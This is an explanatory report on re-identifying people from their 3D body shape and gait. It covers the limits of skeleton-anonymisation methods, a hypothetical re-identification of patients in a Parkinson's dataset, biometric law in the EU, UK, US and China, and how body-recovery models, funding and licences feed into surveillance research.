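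They also tried a linkage attack, in which software decides whether two clips show the same person. It was right for about 67 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If it was equally accurate for matching and non-matching pairs, comparing one clip with a clip of each of the 40 people would match the right person two times in three and wrongly match about 13 of the other 39. At that accuracy, the attack can shorten a list of candidates but can't identify the right person.

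### Altering the movement

Since removing parts of a skeleton does so little, newer defences change the movement. One approach trains a network to add a small correction to every frame:

released position = original position + correction

During training, one set of classifiers predicts the person's identity from the released positions, and another predicts the action. The network learns corrections that make the person harder to identify while keeping the action recognisable. An earlier method by Moon and colleagues computes each correction from a single frame. MIRAGE also uses the preceding frames, so the correction can depend on how the person moves.

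Motion retargeting goes further by transferring a person's movement to someone else's skeleton. *Adversary-Guided Motion Retargeting for Skeleton Anonymization* (2024) separates a recording into one code for the movement and another for private information, then replaces the private code with that of a dummy skeleton. The paper concludes that the result "is anonymous". Carr, Xu and colleagues (2025) published a later version, PMR.

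*MIRAGE* tested these methods and DisentangledTMR, a more elaborate retargeting method, against both kinds of attacker. The last column shows how often software retrained on the altered skeletons recognised the action.

| Method | Identified by unaware attacker | Identified by informed attacker | Actions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.4% | 75.4% | 89.1% |
| Moon and colleagues | 44.3% | 69.4% | 88.7% |
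| MIRAGE | 10.4% | 43.4% | 83.9% |
| PMR | 7.3% | 24.2% | 19.9% |
| DisentangledTMR | 22.1% | 12.2% | 55.4% |

PMR and MIRAGE appear to protect people well until the attacker retrains the identification program. Another informed attacker identified 49.3 percent of MIRAGE's clips, and its developers say it "does not anonymize". DisentangledTMR protects people best. Oddly, the informed attacker did worse against it than the unaware one, but a real attacker could use either program, so the unaware attacker's 22 percent is the safer estimate of the risk. DisentangledTMR also stops software from recognising over a third of the actions it could recognise before.

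Average re-identification rates can hide large differences between people. In MIRAGE's altered data, one attacker unaware of the alterations recognised the most identifiable person in 43.9 percent of clips, but the median person in at most 2.2 percent. MIRAGE also reduced the linkage attack's accuracy to chance, but the linkage software was trained only on unaltered skeletons, so this does not show that an informed attacker would fail.

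Recognising an action is also an easy test of whether the data is still useful. After MIRAGE has moved each joint by an average of 21 cm, software may still tell drinking from waving, but a physiotherapist could hardly trust a stride length measured from those joints.

In a third approach, *Pantomime* uses a model trained on many human movements to convert each pose into a compact code, adds random noise to the code, and converts the result back into a pose. Because the model has learned which poses are plausible, the altered body still moves like a person.

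Pantomime adds the same noise throughout a clip, so averaging frames does not remove it. Noise drawn separately for each frame would be easier to remove, because neighbouring poses are nearly identical and can be averaged. Averaging n frames reduces independent noise to 1/√n of its original size, so averaging nine frames would remove two thirds of it.

The main result, a fall in identification to 10 percent, was a target that Hanisch and colleagues chose and reached by increasing the noise until an informed recogniser's rate fell to that level. When they tried a different recogniser on a variant tuned to 20 percent, it identified the person in more than half of the clips. Combining all of a person's clips raised some identification rates to 100 percent. The preferred version, tuned to 10 percent, withstood both tests much better.

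The 224 people who rated the results found the preferred version natural for ordinary walking but less convincing for the mixed tasks. That may be good enough for an avatar in a video call, but the ratings give little indication of whether the recordings would still be useful for diagnosis.

*Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization* (2023) also trains a network to disguise virtual reality users while preserving their actions. Hanisch and colleagues consider it effective but note that it needs a large training set and works only for the application it was trained on.

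### A hospital's skeleton clips

Clinics already publish movement data without names. Adeli, Klabucar and colleagues (2025) released *CARE-PD*, the largest public archive of 3D walking data for Parkinson's disease, and describe its SMPL bodies as "anonymized". Its data card lists 362 participants in nine groups from eight clinical sites. The archive sets everyone's shape parameters to zero for privacy but keeps their poses and positions, often with their medication status or a clinical score for their gait. The terms of use forbid attempts to identify anyone.

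Suppose a hospital publishes clips of 362 patients in this form, and a private investigator has ordinary video of five named people, two of whom are among the patients. A correct match would reveal that the person is ill, how badly their walking is affected and perhaps whether they take medication. The investigator would need software to compare the video with the hospital's clips, and a way to tell a real match from a coincidence.

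The table shows what the investigator could expect if the software accepts 60 percent of pairs that show the same person and 1 percent of pairs that show different people. The results depend on how far other information narrows the list of possible patients.

| Possible patients | Correct matches | False matches | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 362 | 1.2 | 18 | 6% |
| 40 | 1.2 | 2 | 38% |
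| 10 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 71% |

Knowing which clinic the five people might have attended could shorten the list to about 40 patients, the average size of a group in CARE-PD. Knowing a person's medication could shorten it further. The details that make the dataset useful to researchers therefore also make its patients easier to identify. Grouping each patient's clips under one code adds to the risk, because the software then has several clips of the same person to analyze.

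The attempt is most likely to fail at the comparison. The 60 percent rate is on the high side, because the experiments above trained and tested their recognisers on recordings from the same equipment. MHRGait was far less accurate when its developers trained it on one dataset and tested it on another. Parkinson's symptoms also change with medication and over time, so a patient may walk differently at home and in the clinic. However, a very unusual walk could make a patient easier to recognise than the healthy volunteers in most experiments.

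If the investigator's software assumes everyone is in the dataset, it will assign a patient's record to each of the other three people, who may then suffer the consequences of an illness they do not have.

If a hospital alters the movement in its patient clips enough to prevent matching, it could spoil the measurements doctors need. It could instead share the clips only with approved researchers, or leave out medication and other details that few studies use. Whether the original clips are legally anonymous is a separate question.

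### Clothes and altered images

People who do not control the camera have fewer options. They can wear loose clothes or alter their photographs before posting them. Loose clothes hide girth and disrupt the body's outline, but the MHRGait++ results for changed clothes suggest that better pose recovery weakens this protection.

*Body Shape Privacy in Images* (2019) explores changes to a photograph that would stop software from extracting a person's 3D shape. The changes leave the picture looking much the same to a viewer but cause errors in the program that locates the joints. This should work well against methods like SMPLify, which fit a body to the detected joints. It may not affect HMR and many later systems, which estimate the body directly from pixels.

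There is a more general reason why such changes may fail against other software. For a small change to an image, the effect on a model's error is roughly

ε · |g| · cos θ

where ε is the size of the change, g is the direction in which changing the pixels would increase that model's error fastest, and θ is the angle between g and the change. Someone designing the change for one model can make cos θ equal to 1. Another model has a different g. If cos θ is 0.1 for that model, the change does only a tenth as much damage as one designed for it. A designer can try to mislead several models at once, but this usually requires larger, more visible changes.

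Defences that fool one recognition program can fail against another, or against one that has been retrained. Carr and colleagues cite a finding by Moon's team that changes that fooled one skeleton recogniser did not stop another from identifying people. In a test by Hanisch and colleagues, a retrained program identified more than 60 percent of pictures despite Fawkes, a tool that subtly alters photographs to mislead face recognition.

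Misleading patterns printed on clothes have to work when the fabric folds, from many angles and distances, and after the camera has compressed the video. If a pattern becomes popular, developers can add pictures of it to their training data. A change made to a photograph today would have to work against software released years from now, because the photograph's owner can't update copies that other people have saved.

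## What the law covers when the face is not used

People can do little to hide their build or walk from a camera, so their protection depends largely on what the operator may lawfully do with the video. In the EU, the UK and China, data used by software to recognise someone by their walk generally counts as biometric data. In the United States, this varies by state. A recovered 3D body usually gets less protection if nobody uses it to identify anyone. The law is less settled on tracking an unnamed person through a shop on camera.

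### The European definition

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers all information about an identifiable person and sets stricter rules for biometric data. Data is biometric if it comes from "specific technical processing", relates to someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and can "allow or confirm the unique identification of that natural person". A gait signature computed from ordinary video of someone walking qualifies if it can pick out one person, but the video by itself does not.

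A recovered body clearly meets the first two conditions. The third, unique identification, is harder to judge because the GDPR sets no accuracy threshold. In SRI's experiment, the ten SMPL shape parameters probably identified people too poorly to qualify. MHRGait's joint angles did much better, and a court would have to decide whether that is enough.

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person", with exceptions such as explicit consent. An animation studio that reconstructs an actor's body in 3D has no such purpose, even if the data could identify the actor. The prohibition starts to apply when someone runs a gait recogniser on that data. Article 9 protects health data separately, so it also covers a prediction of liver disease from a named employee's walk.

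A hospital's skeleton clips fall outside the GDPR only if they are anonymous, meaning that nobody can identify the patients by means "reasonably likely to be used". This depends on cost, time and available technology, so clips that are anonymous today may not be once recognition software improves. It can also depend on who holds the data. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data can be personal for an organisation that has the key but not for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone.

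### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their use. Its definition of biometric data, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, omits the GDPR's condition that the data allow or confirm unique identification. However, the European Commission's *Recital 14*, one of the Act's introductory notes, says to interpret the term "in light of" the GDPR. Reading the definition without that condition better fits the Act's rules on emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, because software can infer someone's mood without being able to identify them.

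Recital 15 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists "body shape", "gait" and "posture" among the features that biometric identification can use. It defines identification as comparing a person's biometric data with data stored in a reference database. This excludes verification, such as confirming that an employee is who they claim to be before unlocking a door.

The Act also bans software that uses biometric data to sort individuals by inferred race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban does not include health, age or sex, so it does not cover most of the predictions in the Weizmann study.

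A second ban covers inferring emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines treat inferring emotions from body posture or movement as biometric, but not inferring them from the text of a message. Pain and fatigue do not count as emotions, so an employer could use pose software to detect tired workers without breaching this ban, though the GDPR would still apply.

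The law is less clear on theft detection in shops. The Act bans predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality traits. Under the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban does not cover software that flags dangerous behaviour in a crowd if a person properly reviews each alert. It also generally does not cover businesses protecting their own interests when any prediction of crime is "purely accidental and secondary". Theft-detection software exists mainly to predict theft, so a shop could not comfortably rely on that wording. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice has the final say (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

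These bans have applied since February 2025. High-risk systems, which include most permitted remote biometric identification and emotion recognition, were due to face duties such as testing, documentation and human oversight from August 2026. An amendment described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed those duties. The new date for these systems is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* from AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

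### American lists of identifiers

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is the best-known American biometric law because individuals can sue under it for damages of $1,000 or $5,000. It requires companies to get written consent before collecting a "retina or iris scan, fingerprint, voiceprint, or scan of hand or face geometry". The list omits gait and body shape, and the Act expressly excludes "physical descriptions such as height, weight, hair color, or eye color". A company could argue that SMPL shape parameters are a detailed description of height and weight.

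SAM 3D Body makes that argument harder to make, because some of its output describes the shape of the head and hands. A claimant could call this a scan of hand or face geometry. Courts have accepted that software can produce such a scan from a photograph, but in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024) a federal appeals court held that the data must be able to identify someone. The claimant would have to show that the head and hand data can identify a person.

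California's consumer privacy law and Washington's My Health My Data Act both list "gait patterns or rhythms" that contain identifying information. California mainly requires businesses to tell people that they collect this data and to let them limit some uses. Washington generally requires consent unless the data is necessary for something the person asked for.

San Francisco bans its departments from using software that identifies people "based on an individual's face". The same ordinance requires approval from the city's elected board for gait recognition, though since 2024 police have been able to try new tools for up to a year before getting approval. Oakland extended its face recognition ban in 2021 to other ways of recognising people's bodies or behaviour at a distance.

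### British proposals

UK law kept the GDPR's definition of biometric data after Brexit, including the requirement that the data "allows or confirms the unique identification" of a person. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) gives recognising people by "the way they walk" as an example of biometric technology. It asked whether a new law should cover biometric tools, which identify people; inferential tools, which interpret their movements or emotions; and object-recognition tools, which find things such as bags and jackets.

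The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), published on 4 November, promises government legislation covering the police and other public bodies. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds that a new watchdog could seek a court order to stop a police force using a technology. One planned rule would allow facial recognition only where officers believe wanted people could be present, but the announcement does not extend that rule to gait recognition.

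The government had not yet put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament when the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, published *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) on 17 November. Webster welcomed the plan but asked who would decide whether each use of the technology was acceptable, and how the tests of necessity and proportionality would work. The proposal covers England and Wales, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

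### China's gait standard

China has a national standard for gait data, GB/T 41773-2022, which took effect on 1 May 2023. Digital Policy Alert reports that it sets requirements for consent, processing and storage, and distinguishes identifying people from uses such as scientific research. *GB/T 41773-2022*, a listing of the standard, classes it as recommended, so it does not bind companies as a statute does.

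The standard's definitions directly cover 3D bodies recovered from images. According to one passage, processing a gait recording can produce silhouettes or sequences of 3D human body models. The Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation reuses this passage in its draft standard for police gait searches.

China's binding rules come from its Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which treats biometric data as sensitive. Cameras and identification equipment in public places must be necessary for public security, and operators must put up clear signs. Operators need a person's separate consent to use the images or identification data for any purpose other than public security. The law also covers gait, whereas China's 2025 rules on facial recognition cover only faces.

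### Three test cases

The same software can face very different rules depending on who uses it and why. The table summarises how three uses would probably fare.

| Place | Live gait search for a suspect | Tracking an unnamed shopper | Police search of old footage by build and clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Banned, with exceptions for serious crimes | Probably biometric if software recognises the body | Stricter rules if software recognises one person's body |
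| UK | Allowed if strictly necessary | Similar to the EU | Similar to the EU, with new rules possible |
| US | Depends mainly on the city | Depends on the state | Few specific rules |
| China | Allowed for public security | Separate consent needed for marketing | Allowed for public security |

#### A live search for a named suspect

Suppose police have video of a murder suspect walking and want cameras at a railway station to alert them if he passes. In the EU, this is real-time remote biometric identification, which the AI Act bans for law enforcement in public places, with some exceptions. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* lists the exceptions as searching for victims, preventing imminent threats, and locating people suspected of certain crimes. Those crimes include murder but not ordinary theft. Limiting searches to specific people also keeps watch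 lists short, which reduces false alarms.

Even for a murder suspect, police can run such a search only if the country has passed a law allowing it. They must assess the effect on people's rights and normally get approval from a judge or an independent authority first. In an emergency, they can start the search and request approval within 24 hours. According to *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, this ban covers only the use of such systems, so it does not stop a company from selling one.

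British police could search for someone by gait today if it was strictly necessary for a law enforcement purpose. They would also need clear rules on whom to look for and where. In 2020, the Court of Appeal found South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition unlawful, partly because its policies left officers too much discretion on both points, and the same reasoning should apply to gait. If police search covertly, they also have to follow UK surveillance law.

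No general US federal statute specifically governs police use of gait recognition. The Illinois law does not apply to state or local police, so whether they can legally use it depends mostly on local rules and constitutional limits on searches.

In China, police could rely on public security as a legal justification. The Beijing draft, which police wrote with Watrix and another company, would require software to rank the right person first at least 80 percent of the time in a database of 100,000 people, and 70 percent in a database of a million. These are closed-set scores, meaning that everyone searched for is in the database. The draft sets no limit on false matches for people who are not in it.

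#### An unnamed shopper

A store might track a woman from the entrance to the checkout by recognising her build and walk on each camera, without ever learning her name. Labelling her "visitor 412" does not make the data anonymous under the GDPR, because the store can still single her out.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, used a shop as an example in its 2020 guidelines on video cameras. The shop is not processing biometric data for unique identification if it only estimates customers' age and sex to choose an advertisement, but it is if it stores templates of their physical characteristics to recognise them on other cameras, even if it doesn't know their names. It would then usually need explicit consent, which is hard to get from everyone who walks in. Tracking a customer by her red coat would avoid the biometric rules, but not the rest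 of the GDPR.

The AI Act is less helpful here. A list of today's visitors could count as a reference database, but it is debatable whether matching someone to "visitor 412" establishes her identity. The ban on live identification would not apply to the store in any case, because it covers only law enforcement.

A British store would face much the same GDPR test. Page's (2026) main objection to the Home Office's original plan, in *Two cameras, two rules*, is that the new law would apply only to the police, although shops also use live facial recognition in public places. The government has since promised a separate code for businesses that use facial recognition against crime. Tracking shoppers for marketing would not fit that description.

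Illinois law probably would not cover the store if it used only build and gait. California and Washington define a consumer as a person "however identified, including by any unique identifier", and a visitor number could count as such an identifier. New York City requires businesses to put up a sign if they use physical characteristics to identify customers. In China, the store would need the woman's separate consent to use the tracking for marketing.

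#### Old footage, build and clothing

A police search of recorded street video can involve two steps with different legal consequences. Suppose officers are looking for a heavily built man in a green jacket. Software first finds everyone who fits that description, which does not uniquely identify anyone. An officer then selects one man and uses the software to find him on other cameras. If the software matches him by body shape, it is probably processing biometric data, which EU police may do only when strictly necessary.

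The AI Act regulates searches of recorded video less strictly than live searches. Police who use biometric identification to look for a suspect in recorded video will need approval within 48 hours of starting, except for an initial identification based on facts directly linked to the crime. These rules are among the Act's high-risk duties, so they are also delayed until December 2027.

The Home Office's consultation gives a nearly identical search as an example of object recognition, in which police trace a man by the colour and style of his jacket. The man's build does not fit neatly into any of the consultation's three groups, because it is not an object, and describing it neither identifies him nor infers what he is doing. A law that followed those groups closely could therefore fail to cover the use of build in the search.

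Most American face recognition bans do not cover searches that don't use the face, and police already run such searches with Veritone's Track. New Orleans is unusual because in 2020 its council banned software that tracks people by their characteristics, though it later loosened parts of the ordinance. Constitutional law may also set limits. In 2021, a federal appeals court ruled against Baltimore's aerial surveillance programme. People appeared in its images as little more than dots, but police could work out who they were from weeks of recorded movements.

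The Beijing draft describes how to trace a person's route. The software starts with a known sighting and searches nearby cameras for the same gait. It adds good matches to the person's stored samples and searches again around each new sighting, then across the whole network. If it added a stranger's walk to the samples by mistake, later searches would be more likely to follow the stranger. The draft requires operators to keep compressed video for at least 90 days and recommends keeping gait features permanently. National rules from 2025 require operators to delete public security video after 30 days once it has served its purpose, but permanent gait features would keep a person searchable long after the video was deleted.

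### Broad and narrow rules

Supporters of broad rules worry that operators will get around a law that covers only faces by identifying people from their gait or build. JUSTICE (2026), a British legal charity, wants police legislation to be "technology-neutral" and to cover any tool that identifies, monitors or profiles people. In 2021, the European Data Protection Board called for a general ban on automated recognition of people in public spaces, including by their gait. Biometric Update's *EU data watchdog publishes guidelines on facial recognition in policing* describes the board's later position as softer, although the board still considered remote identification in public "highly undesirable".

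Systems that combine several traits strengthen the case for rules that cover more than faces. FarSight merges face, gait and body shape into one score, and the Beijing draft stores all three in one database. If a law covered only faces, it would be unclear whether it applied when the software gave a blurred face almost no weight. Traits that identify people less accurately than faces may also need tighter limits, because they flag more innocent people.

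In his *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026), Jonathan Hall, the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation, cautions against a detailed law covering every emerging technology, because it could stop police using techniques that others take for granted. He argues that some inferences by AI may be similar in principle to ordinary detective work. He suggests that a regulator give provisional permission for new tools and review it later. Rules that covered every 3D body recovered from an image could also burden clinics and animation studios.

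Rules that depend on use, like the GDPR's, avoid much of that burden. Hall's concern about detail is harder to answer, because nobody has published reliable error rates for gait recognition on ordinary streets, and a legislature can't set a sensible accuracy requirement without them. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, proposes putting general rules and safeguards in an act of Parliament and the details for each technology in secondary rules, which are easier to change. For gait recognition, the act could require approval for each search and independent testing from the start, and regulators could set error limits once they have test results.

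## How body-recovery research reaches surveillance

Biometric law mostly binds whoever runs the cameras, but much of the software they could use began with researchers working on animation, robotics or medicine. Anyone can download a released body model and build a recogniser on it, and the US intelligence community has funded some of the research that did so. Companies also cite computer vision papers in thousands of patents, although these patents are weaker evidence of surveillance than the best-known study of them suggests. Some developers forbid surveillance in their licences, but they would struggle to detect a breach, and the clauses may not stop a government.

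### From a released model to a recogniser

Body-recovery research can reach surveillance very directly. *MHRGait* takes all its body-recovery components from Meta unchanged and trains only the gait recogniser. This did not require Meta's cooperation or knowledge. If Meta releases a more accurate version, the developers can substitute it and may identify people better without working on body recovery themselves.

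Zhu and colleagues used three published networks to build SEAS, the re-identification system that uses 3D bodies only in training. They used SPIN to recover SMPL bodies from video, PIFu to reconstruct the body's surface from single images, and a third network to remove the background. The finished recogniser contains none of these networks, so inspecting it would not show that they were used.

Datasets reach surveillance the same way. Developers use BEDLAM, a collection of synthetic images of moving people, and AMASS, an archive of motion-capture recordings converted to 3D bodies, to train body-recovery networks. Other researchers can then use those networks to identify people without handling the original data.

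### Intelligence funding

Funding notes give the most direct evidence of a surveillance purpose. The SEAS paper acknowledges support from IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, under contract 2022-21102100007. *Recognizing People by Body Shape Using Deep Networks of Images and Words* has a similar note, with a contract number ending in 005. Because the numbers are nearly identical, the contracts probably came from a single funding round, most likely for BRIAR, IARPA's long-range identification programme, which began in November 2021.

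IARPA has said that it wants BRIAR's results for security purposes, but the notes do not show that an agency has used either system. The SEAS note permits the US government to copy and distribute the paper, and includes a disclaimer that the paper's conclusions do not necessarily represent official policy. It does not cover rights to the software, though the contract may.

In these two cases, the money went to researchers who identify people. SEAS used SMPL, which a separate group had designed for animation software. An intelligence agency can therefore benefit from body-recovery research it didn't fund.

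### Tracing papers through patents

Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023), in *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, tried to measure how often computer vision research as a whole leads to surveillance. *Nature* published the final version in June 2025. They collected more than 19,000 papers from 1990 to 2020 from CVPR, the field's leading conference, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. Their method for matching papers to patents found 78 percent of the links that exist, and over 99 percent of the links it found were correct.

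The study's general definition of surveillance is "an entity gathering, extracting, or attending to data connectable to other persons", which is broad enough to include a clinic that films a patient's walk. In practice, the study measured surveillance differently, by reading a sample of documents and searching all the patents for certain words.

#### The hand-read sample

Six researchers read 100 papers published between 2010 and 2020, and 100 patents that cite them. They labeled each document with the most specific kind of human data it targeted.

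| Target | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Body parts, such as faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies | 36% | 38% |
| Human spaces, such as homes and streets | 18% | 16% |
| Other personal or social data | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified | 9% | 13% |
| Only non-human data | 1% | 1% |

The first four rows add up to the 90 percent of papers and 86 percent of patents that extracted data about humans. These are the study's headline figures, and Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!* gives the same ones for the published version. They include work on recognising the contents of an office, whether or not anyone is in it. The 71 percent of papers and 65 percent of patents that dealt with bodies or body parts are more relevant to body recovery.

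The patents were more likely than the papers to state a use that involves controlling people. One patent proposed automated patrols of the US borders with Canada and Mexico. None of the 200 documents guaranteed that the data would stay under the control of the person it described.

#### The keyword count

For the full collection, Kalluri and colleagues counted a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained any of 57 words or phrases. Some clearly suggest surveillance, such as "reidentification", "prisoner" and "surveillance" itself. Others are ordinary words, including "hand", "face", "man", "office", "street" and "recommend". As described, the rule would count a patent for a robot that picks up boxes if it called the gripper a hand. "Gait" is not on the list, so a gait recognition patent would be counted only if it contained a word or phrase that is.

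The researchers tested each word by reading ten randomly chosen patents that contained it, and dropped unreliable words such as "store". A sample of ten can miss a fairly common problem. If a word were misleading in one patent out of ten, the sample would have a 35 percent chance of including no misleading example.

The study reports that the number of papers linked to surveillance patents rose more than fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s, comparing eight years of papers from each decade. The calculation is simple:

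1990s: 664 papers cited in patents × 50% = 332

2010s: 2,327 papers cited in patents × 79% ≈ 1,838

Most of the rise came from growth in the number of papers cited by at least one patent. If the share linked to surveillance had stayed at 50 percent, the total would still have risen 3.5-fold.

The share itself also needs care, because a paper counts if even one of the patents citing it contains a listed word. Suppose that 30 percent of patents contain one by accident. The chance that a paper cited by n patents counts is then

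1 − 0.7ⁿ

which is 30 percent for one patent and 83 percent for five. This helps explain how 79 percent of the papers from the 2010s could count when only about half of the patents in the whole collection (some 11,000 of 23,000) did. It also makes the study's claim of a "fieldwide norm" less striking. The claim is that most cited papers had a link to surveillance at 74 percent of institutions and in 83 percent of countries. According to Trinity College Dublin, where one of the researchers works, Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon and MIT produced the most such papers.

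The share for the 2010s may still grow, because those papers have had less time to be cited in patents than papers from the 1990s.

The study includes 3D reconstruction, but none of its figures is specific to human mesh recovery. It also covers only CVPR, so it omits the original SMPL paper, published in a graphics journal, and SMPLify, presented at another conference.

### People called "objects"

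Kalluri and colleagues also found that papers and patents often make human data hard to notice by calling people "objects". Some do this explicitly. One patent mentions "objects such as people and vehicles", and one paper defines the word to include human body parts. Other documents never mention people in the main text. A paper on classifying objects included "person" and "person sitting" among its categories, but showed them only in tiny print in a figure. Another paper, on finding the important regions of an image, did not mention people at all, though its test data included pedestrians.

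Myra Cheng, one of the researchers, argues in 404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings* that this language makes it easier for developers to ignore the consequences of their work for people. "Object" is also an innocent, convenient word for anything a program detects, since the same method can draw boxes around cars, dogs and pedestrians. Whatever the reason for the word, someone who searches for research on people will miss papers that mention only objects.

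Human mesh recovery is less prone to this problem because it is hard to describe without mentioning people. A paper can still describe the result as animation or motion analysis and not mention identification.

### What a citing patent can show

Companies patent many inventions that they never build, and a patent may cite a paper only as background or to explain how the invention differs from it. The study describes papers as "used in" surveillance patents, which is more than a citation can establish. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Wake up call for AI* (2025) more carefully says that most of the patents "can be used in surveillance technologies".

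A related objection is that recording or analysing people is not always surveillance. Castro (2023) argued this in *No, AI Is Not a Surveillance Technology*, before the *Nature* study appeared. He was responding to a similar claim by Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal. He complained that the American Civil Liberties Union defines surveillance technology so broadly that the term covers televisions and routers. He preferred to ask what a technology is mainly for, and contrasted wiretaps, which exist for surveillance, with binoculars, which people also use at football matches.

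SMPL would pass Castro's test, but a gait recogniser built for border security probably would not. The test is a sensible way to decide which products to regulate, but a poor way to predict how research will be used, because SEAS used SMPL to identify people regardless of SMPL's intended purpose.

Kalluri and colleagues reply that they relied on uses described in the papers and patents themselves, so their findings do not depend on unforeseen misuse. This is a good answer for the documents they read closely, although a developer who says a method can detect people has not said that anyone should watch them. The keyword count does not measure intentions at all. The researchers also call their results a lower bound, partly because some documents obscure their use of human data. That accounts for surveillance patents the search missed, but not for harmless ones it included.

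Their colleague Luca Soldaini gave 404 Media a more persuasive answer. A self-driving car has to detect pedestrians to avoid hitting them, but it also records them without their consent, and police have asked for such recordings as evidence. The example shows that benign systems do get reused for surveillance, but not how often.

Jathan Sadowski, who wrote a commentary on the study for *Nature*, agreed with its main conclusion. Scimex quotes him as saying the study reveals "an intimate relationship between academic research and surveillance applications". The hand-read sample supports the weaker claim that computer vision researchers mostly study people and the places where they live. The fivefold rise is less reliable as a measure of surveillance because it depends heavily on the word list.

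### What the licences forbid

Developers can try to block this route by attaching conditions to their models and data. The table shows what the licences for several important releases permit. "Not named" means the licence does not specifically mention that use.

| Release | General permission | Surveillance | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMPL-X (body, hands and face) | Non-commercial | Forbidden | Forbidden |
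| BEDLAM (synthetic images) | Non-commercial | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| MANO (hands), current licence | Non-commercial | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| VIBE and PARE (body recovery) | Non-commercial | Not named | Not named |
| AMASS (recorded motion) | Non-commercial | Not named | Not named |
| SPIN (body recovery) | Any use | Allowed | Allowed |
| SMPL-Body (SMPL without its shape directions) | Any use | Allowed | Allowed |
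| SAM 3D Body | Commercial use allowed | Not named | Restricted |
| MHR (Meta's body model) | Any use | Allowed | Allowed |

#### SMPL and its successors

SMPL-X has the strictest terms. Its licence, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Software Copyright License for non-commercial scientific research purposes*, forbids "commercial, pornographic, military, or surveillance" use and using the software to train other systems for those purposes. BEDLAM has the same two bans, in the institute's *Data & Software Copyright License for non-commercial scientific research purposes*. Neither licence defines surveillance or mentions biometrics.

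The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems words its licence terms differently from one release to another. Its terms for MANO now ban military and surveillance use, but another version, covering MANO and a version of SMPL with hands, explicitly bans only commercial use, as does the licence for AMASS. The *Additional Licenses* page of MMHuman3D, an open-source toolkit for body recovery, reproduces the terms for VIBE and PARE, which explicitly ban commercial and pornographic use, and those for SPIN, which do not restrict use at all.

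Whether a licence explicitly bans surveillance matters less for a police force than for a university. VIBE's licence doesn't mention surveillance, but it allows only non-commercial research, education and art, so it already rules out an operational police search. An explicit ban mainly affects researchers who develop surveillance methods without selling them.

SMPL comes in two forms. The Max Planck Society's *SMPL-BODY Creative Commons License* lets anyone use a body's mesh, skeleton and pose corrections for any purpose, with credit. It excludes the shape directions, which turn shape parameters into different builds. Those are part of the full model, which Loper and colleagues offer with up to 300 shape parameters to people who register and accept a separate licence. The SMPL-X terms are not a reliable guide to what that licence forbids, because the institute words its licences so differently.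 VIBE and PARE users must also accept the full model's licence, because both programs include SMPL.

None of this shows that Zhu and colleagues broke a licence. University research can be non-commercial science even when an intelligence agency pays for it, and they may have had separate permission. Max Planck can grant permission in writing, and *The SMPL Model Licenses* lists two paid licences that Meshcapade offers companies, one for commercial products and one for internal research. Meshcapade has the exclusive right to sub-license SMPL to its customers, according to Meshcapade's *The SMPL Model*.

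#### SAM 3D Body

Yang and colleagues released SAM 3D Body under Meta's *SAM License* (2025), which allows commercial use and mentions neither surveillance nor biometrics. The license requires users to obey privacy and data protection laws, which already apply to them. A police gait search that is legal where it takes place would therefore probably comply.

The licence restricts military use and espionage, but its wording is ambiguous. It prohibits activities under US arms-export rules and "end uses prohibited by Trade Controls, including those related to military or warfare purposes". This could mean all military uses, or only those that sanctions and export controls already prohibit. *LibreSAM3DBodyh-mesh*, the page for an unofficial copy of the model, follows the broader reading and states that military use and espionage are prohibited. Meta's *DINOv3 License*, which covers an image network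 that one version of SAM 3D Body builds on, contains the same passage. The MHR body model is released under Apache 2.0, a more permissive licence with no such restriction.

### Whether a clause can bind a government

A government employee who downloads SMPL-X accepts the same terms as anyone else. If the employee then uses it for surveillance, the licence ends automatically, and further copying could infringe copyright. But under US law, copyright and patent owners can generally claim only compensation when the federal government uses their work without permission. A court can't order the government to stop, and the same protection covers contractors who act with its authorisation.

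In *Allen v. Cooper* (2020), the Supreme Court held that American states are generally immune from copyright claims for damages, although a court may still be able to order state officials to stop infringing. City police forces do not share that immunity, so a licence clause could restrain a city police department more than it would the FBI.

### Whether it can bind a lab that retrains the model

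The SMPL-X ban on training applies directly to a lab that uses the software to develop a surveillance system. Meta's licence covers modified versions of SAM 3D Body and requires anyone who distributes them to pass on the same terms, so a lab can't remove the restrictions by fine-tuning the model.

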